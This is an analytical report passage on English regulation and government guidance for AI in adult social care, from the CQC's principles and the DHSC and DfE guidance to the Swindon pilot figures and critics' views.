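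The CQC addressed every service it regulates, from hospitals to home care agencies. It confirmed that its general duties apply to AI and added eleven principles, which it said providers "must" follow to comply with the regulations when using AI. Several are more specific than the duties. AI may support human decisions but not replace them. People must have enough information about the role of AI in their care to make informed choices, and a non-digital alternative if they need one. Providers must also assess the risks to privacy, train the staff who use the tools, and have a way to investigate when something goes wrong.

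Despite the word "must", the principles are the CQC's reading of regulations that already bind care providers. The CQC cannot create new legal duties by publishing a web page. An inspector who found that a care home had ignored one of the principles would still have to show which regulation the home had breached. The distinction may matter little in practice, since few managers would want to dispute a finding with the body that rates them.

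The CQC gave little detail about social care. Its list of current uses of AI includes X-rays, GP notes and home sensors, but not care plans. It is writing new assessment frameworks, which inspectors will use to judge services, and published drafts for each sector in March 2026. The CQC says the drafts mention AI as a form of innovation to encourage. The frameworks cover care as a whole, although the trade site HTN's *CQC progresses regulatory model and assessment frameworks for AI* presents them as frameworks for AI.

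During 2026/27 and beyond, the CQC plans to work out how a provider's use of AI should affect registration, inspection, ratings and enforcement. It says only that it "may" write AI guidance for particular sectors. It also says that neither using AI nor avoiding it leads to a particular rating.

### DHSC's guidance for care providers

On 29 September 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published *Using AI in adult social care*, an update of the July 2025 guidance, according to Dementia Community's *Updated guidance and resources published*. It appeared in the department's *Digitising adult social care* (2026), a collection that took over material from the Digitising Social Care website. The guidance now came from a government department but was still advisory.

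The department covers each use of AI in turn, from care planning to business plans and staff management. Its section on care planning comes closest to answering the Oxford group's questions. It says that a member of the care staff must check any plan written with AI for accuracy, and that the provider must not breach data protection law. Providers are already bound by data protection law. No specific law requires them to review the plans, though the CQC could treat a failure to do so as poor governance.

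The department admits that the evidence on care plans is limited, but it is less careful about other products. In its section on sensors, it says that an AI system can "think independently", much like a human. A sensor that warns of a fall has matched a pattern in someone's movements, and a night worker who believes it has judgement may stop checking on residents it has not flagged. The same section links to a case study in which one care home cut falls by 84%. Four months earlier, in *Developing evidence standards for digital technologies in adult social care* (2026), the department was still working out what evidence there should be for such products.

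### The joint guidance of November 2026

The fourth text came from DHSC and the Department for Education, which is responsible for children's social care in England. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published on 20 November, sets out both departments' position and comes with a quick guide for practitioners. It is mainly for councils, but its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. The departments describe it as a foundation and expect to add to it.

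The guidance published in November is non-statutory. Councils have a legal duty to act under the statutory guidance that accompanies the Care Act, but they have no legal duty to follow the November guidance. Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, part of its staff procedures, had noted earlier in the year that there was no statutory guidance on the subject.

At the launch, the government called the guidance "a single national reference point" for leaders, practitioners and sector organisations. It said the principles covered governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. But DHSC had published separate guidance for care providers seven weeks earlier, and the CQC had its own eleven principles. Care home managers therefore have three official texts to read, including the national guidance, which is mainly meant for other readers.

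### The Swindon figures

The Department of Health and Social Care's press release for the launch, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), cites a pilot at Swindon Borough Council. Social workers there used an AI tool for Care Act assessments, in which a council finds out what care and support an adult needs. The department reports a 63% reduction in administrative time and gives average times for two tasks. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from its figures.

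| Task | Before | With the AI tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment conversation | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 67% |
| Writing up the assessment | 4 hours | 1.5 hours | 62.5% |
| Both together | 5.5 hours | 2 hours | 64% |

The 63% could be the reduction for the two tasks together, which is 63.6% before rounding, or for the write-up alone. The difference matters because only the write-up is plainly paperwork. The conversation is how the social worker learns what the person wants and what has become difficult at home. It may have become shorter because nobody had to stop and take notes, which would be a gain, or because the social worker asked fewer questions.

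These figures measure time, not accuracy or the quality of care. Judging those would require comparing assessments made with and without the tool, and checking whether the quicker ones missed needs or led to more complaints. The press release does not link to an evaluation or state how many social workers took part, how many assessments they did, or whether the write-up time includes correcting the tool's mistakes. It does report that, besides saving time, the tool particularly helped staff with visual impairments and those whose first language is not English.

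The department's other example is Hey Geraldine, an assistant that staff at Peterborough's council built from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It answered more than 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes on each, or roughly 300 hours in all. The department does not say how many of the answers were right.

### Drafting a care plan under the new guidance

A care home manager might want staff to use a chatbot to draft the care plan of a new resident with dementia. Before 2025, she would have had only the CQC's general duties, data protection law and some general advice on digital products to guide her. The table shows how much the CQC's statement and DHSC's guidance on care planning would help her now.

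| Question | What she now knows | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| May staff use AI for this? | Yes. DHSC describes it as an existing use, and the CQC encourages AI that benefits people | Whether this product is good enough, since the CQC approves none |
| May they enter the resident's details? | Only within data protection law, and after assessing the risks to privacy | Whether this company's terms and storage are acceptable |
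| Must she tell the resident? | Yes. People should know the role of AI in their care | How much to explain, and whether to write the plan by hand if he objects |
| Does a chatbot count as equipment? | Yes. The CQC gives AI as an example of equipment that must be safe | What would show that it is safe |
| Must somebody check the draft? | Yes, a member of care staff | Who should do it, and how thoroughly |

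She knows much more than she did. She can tell staff not to paste a resident's notes into free chatbots on their phones, and not to file a draft without reading it. The decisions left to her are harder. One is especially hard because the resident has dementia and may be unable to understand an explanation of the software, let alone agree to its use. The law on mental capacity lets others make decisions in his best interests, but the CQC's statement does not discuss how this applies to an AI tool.

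Consent to care also does not determine what the home may do with his data. Consent is only one of several legal grounds on which data protection law allows organisations to use personal data. The manager might be able to rely on another, but she would need to know which, and a small home is unlikely to have a lawyer to ask.

Checking the draft for accuracy may also miss what the chatbot left out. Any careful reader with the resident's notes can correct a false statement that he takes sugar in his tea. But only somebody who knows him, or who has talked to his family, would notice if the draft didn't mention that he becomes frightened when a man helps him wash. The manager would do well to have that person check the draft, although any member of care staff would satisfy the department's instruction.

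The November guidance applies to her only in principle, but it may affect her indirectly if her council follows it and writes conditions into its contracts.

### What critics say, and the CQC's reasons

In her briefing for VODG, Bowgen-Nicholas welcomed the CQC's statement but wrote that it was "far from clear" whether the regulator had the specialist expertise, resources or capacity to assess complex AI systems. Providers might build elaborate governance systems while inspectors keep checking the usual things. She advises care providers on AI and compliance, so she gains if they take the subject seriously, and she gives no examples of poor inspections. But the CQC partly concedes her point, saying it still needs to build its own "internal capability".

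Inspectors may need less expertise than she suggests. She expects them to ask who approved a tool, what assessment came first, how the provider monitors risks, what training staff had, how staff check decisions, and what evidence shows that the tool benefits people. An inspector can ask the first five questions without knowing how a language model works. The last is much harder, and a home with good records could answer the others well while its care plans grew more generic.

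The survey of 26 care leaders that Lepone reported on 5 October 2026 found that they were still unclear about governance and did not "feel empowered by regulators and commissioners". Partners in the Oxford Project helped carry it out. Dementia Community's *Report documenting care leaders’ experiences of using AI published* describes it as part of a qualitative study, which can show what worries people but not how common the worry is. The respondents almost certainly answered before DHSC published its guidance on 29 September, so their answers don't show whether that guidance helped.

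Lacey (2026) provides broader evidence in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, a DHSC-funded report for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a charity that advises the sector. He drew on talks with four technology suppliers and two sector partners, and on a session in August attended by 54 people from councils and elsewhere in the sector. He does not present the report as formal research, and it is mostly about councils. Consent was the most prominent concern, because councils were taking different approaches to it and people who depend on a service may not feel free to refuse. Participants also asked whether staff should use AI at all when assessing someone's mental capacity.

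Lacey's contributors agreed that a human should check what AI produces, but they wanted to know what a meaningful check involves in a busy service. They distinguished transcription, which records what a person said, from inference, where the software adds an interpretation. A social worker who reads "seems low in mood" in a fluent summary may adopt the judgement without noticing that it came from the software. Contributors also found time savings easier to demonstrate than effects on wellbeing or fairness, and some feared that pressure to save money would rush councils into using AI. They raised these points before the autumn guidance, but the department's instruction to review care plans does not explain what a meaningful check involves.

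The CQC gives several reasons for relying on its existing rules. Its job is to make sure that care meets the same standards "regardless of technology". The risks of AI differ between settings, and the technology keeps changing. The government wants regulation that encourages innovation, and other bodies, such as the medical devices regulator, have their own responsibilities.

These are good reasons not to write a new set of rules for AI, and they also count against approving products. In March 2026 Lobont suggested national guidance or registries of suppliers, because most care providers are too small to vet what they buy. But the same chatbot may be harmless when it suggests a quiz for the lounge and dangerous when it drafts advice on feeding someone who has trouble swallowing, and a manager would learn little about that danger from an approved list. A registry could still help managers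 check facts that do not depend on the setting, such as where a company stores data.

The CQC's reasons are a much weaker explanation for why it has published no worked examples. It could describe an acceptable and an unacceptable use of AI in a care plan under the regulations it already enforces, and revise the page when the technology changed. Lacey's council participants asked for "earlier national guidance, even where the position remains provisional". Managers might copy the acceptable example without thinking about their own residents, but most of them would still be better off with an example.

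### Evidence of the Oxford Project's influence

The best evidence that the Oxford Project had some influence is the September guidance from the Department of Health and Social Care. In its opening summary, the department credits the project with bringing the sector together to discuss the ethics of AI, and links to the project's own guidance.

The link does not show that the project changed what the department itself wrote. The 2025 version of the text developed from meetings of care providers. The Digital Care Hub, one of the project's founding partners, published an account of how that version came about, so it may well have helped produce it. The department also refers care providers to the hub with questions about the official data security toolkit, and the recommendation may have resulted partly from that relationship as well as from the project's campaign. Because the recommendation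 credits the project as a whole, it is not evidence that Casson's own articles and talks had an effect.

There is no comparable evidence for the CQC's statement. The CQC says it aligned its principles with those of the British Medical Association and the World Health Organization, which were written for healthcare, and it does not mention the Oxford Project. Its principles share words such as "transparency" and "accountability" with the project's material, but most lists of AI principles use such words.

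Otherwise, the order of events is almost the only evidence of whether the calls had any influence. The government promised standards and guidance in January 2025, before the project made its six calls, so the calls cannot have prompted that promise. The promise did follow the February 2024 statement, but a general election and a change of government came between the two. The press release for the November guidance does not mention the project, and the guidance had other possible origins. The Department for Education had run a call for evidence on AI in children's social care, which closed on 1 May 2026, and DHSC had paid for Lacey's work partly to inform future guidance.
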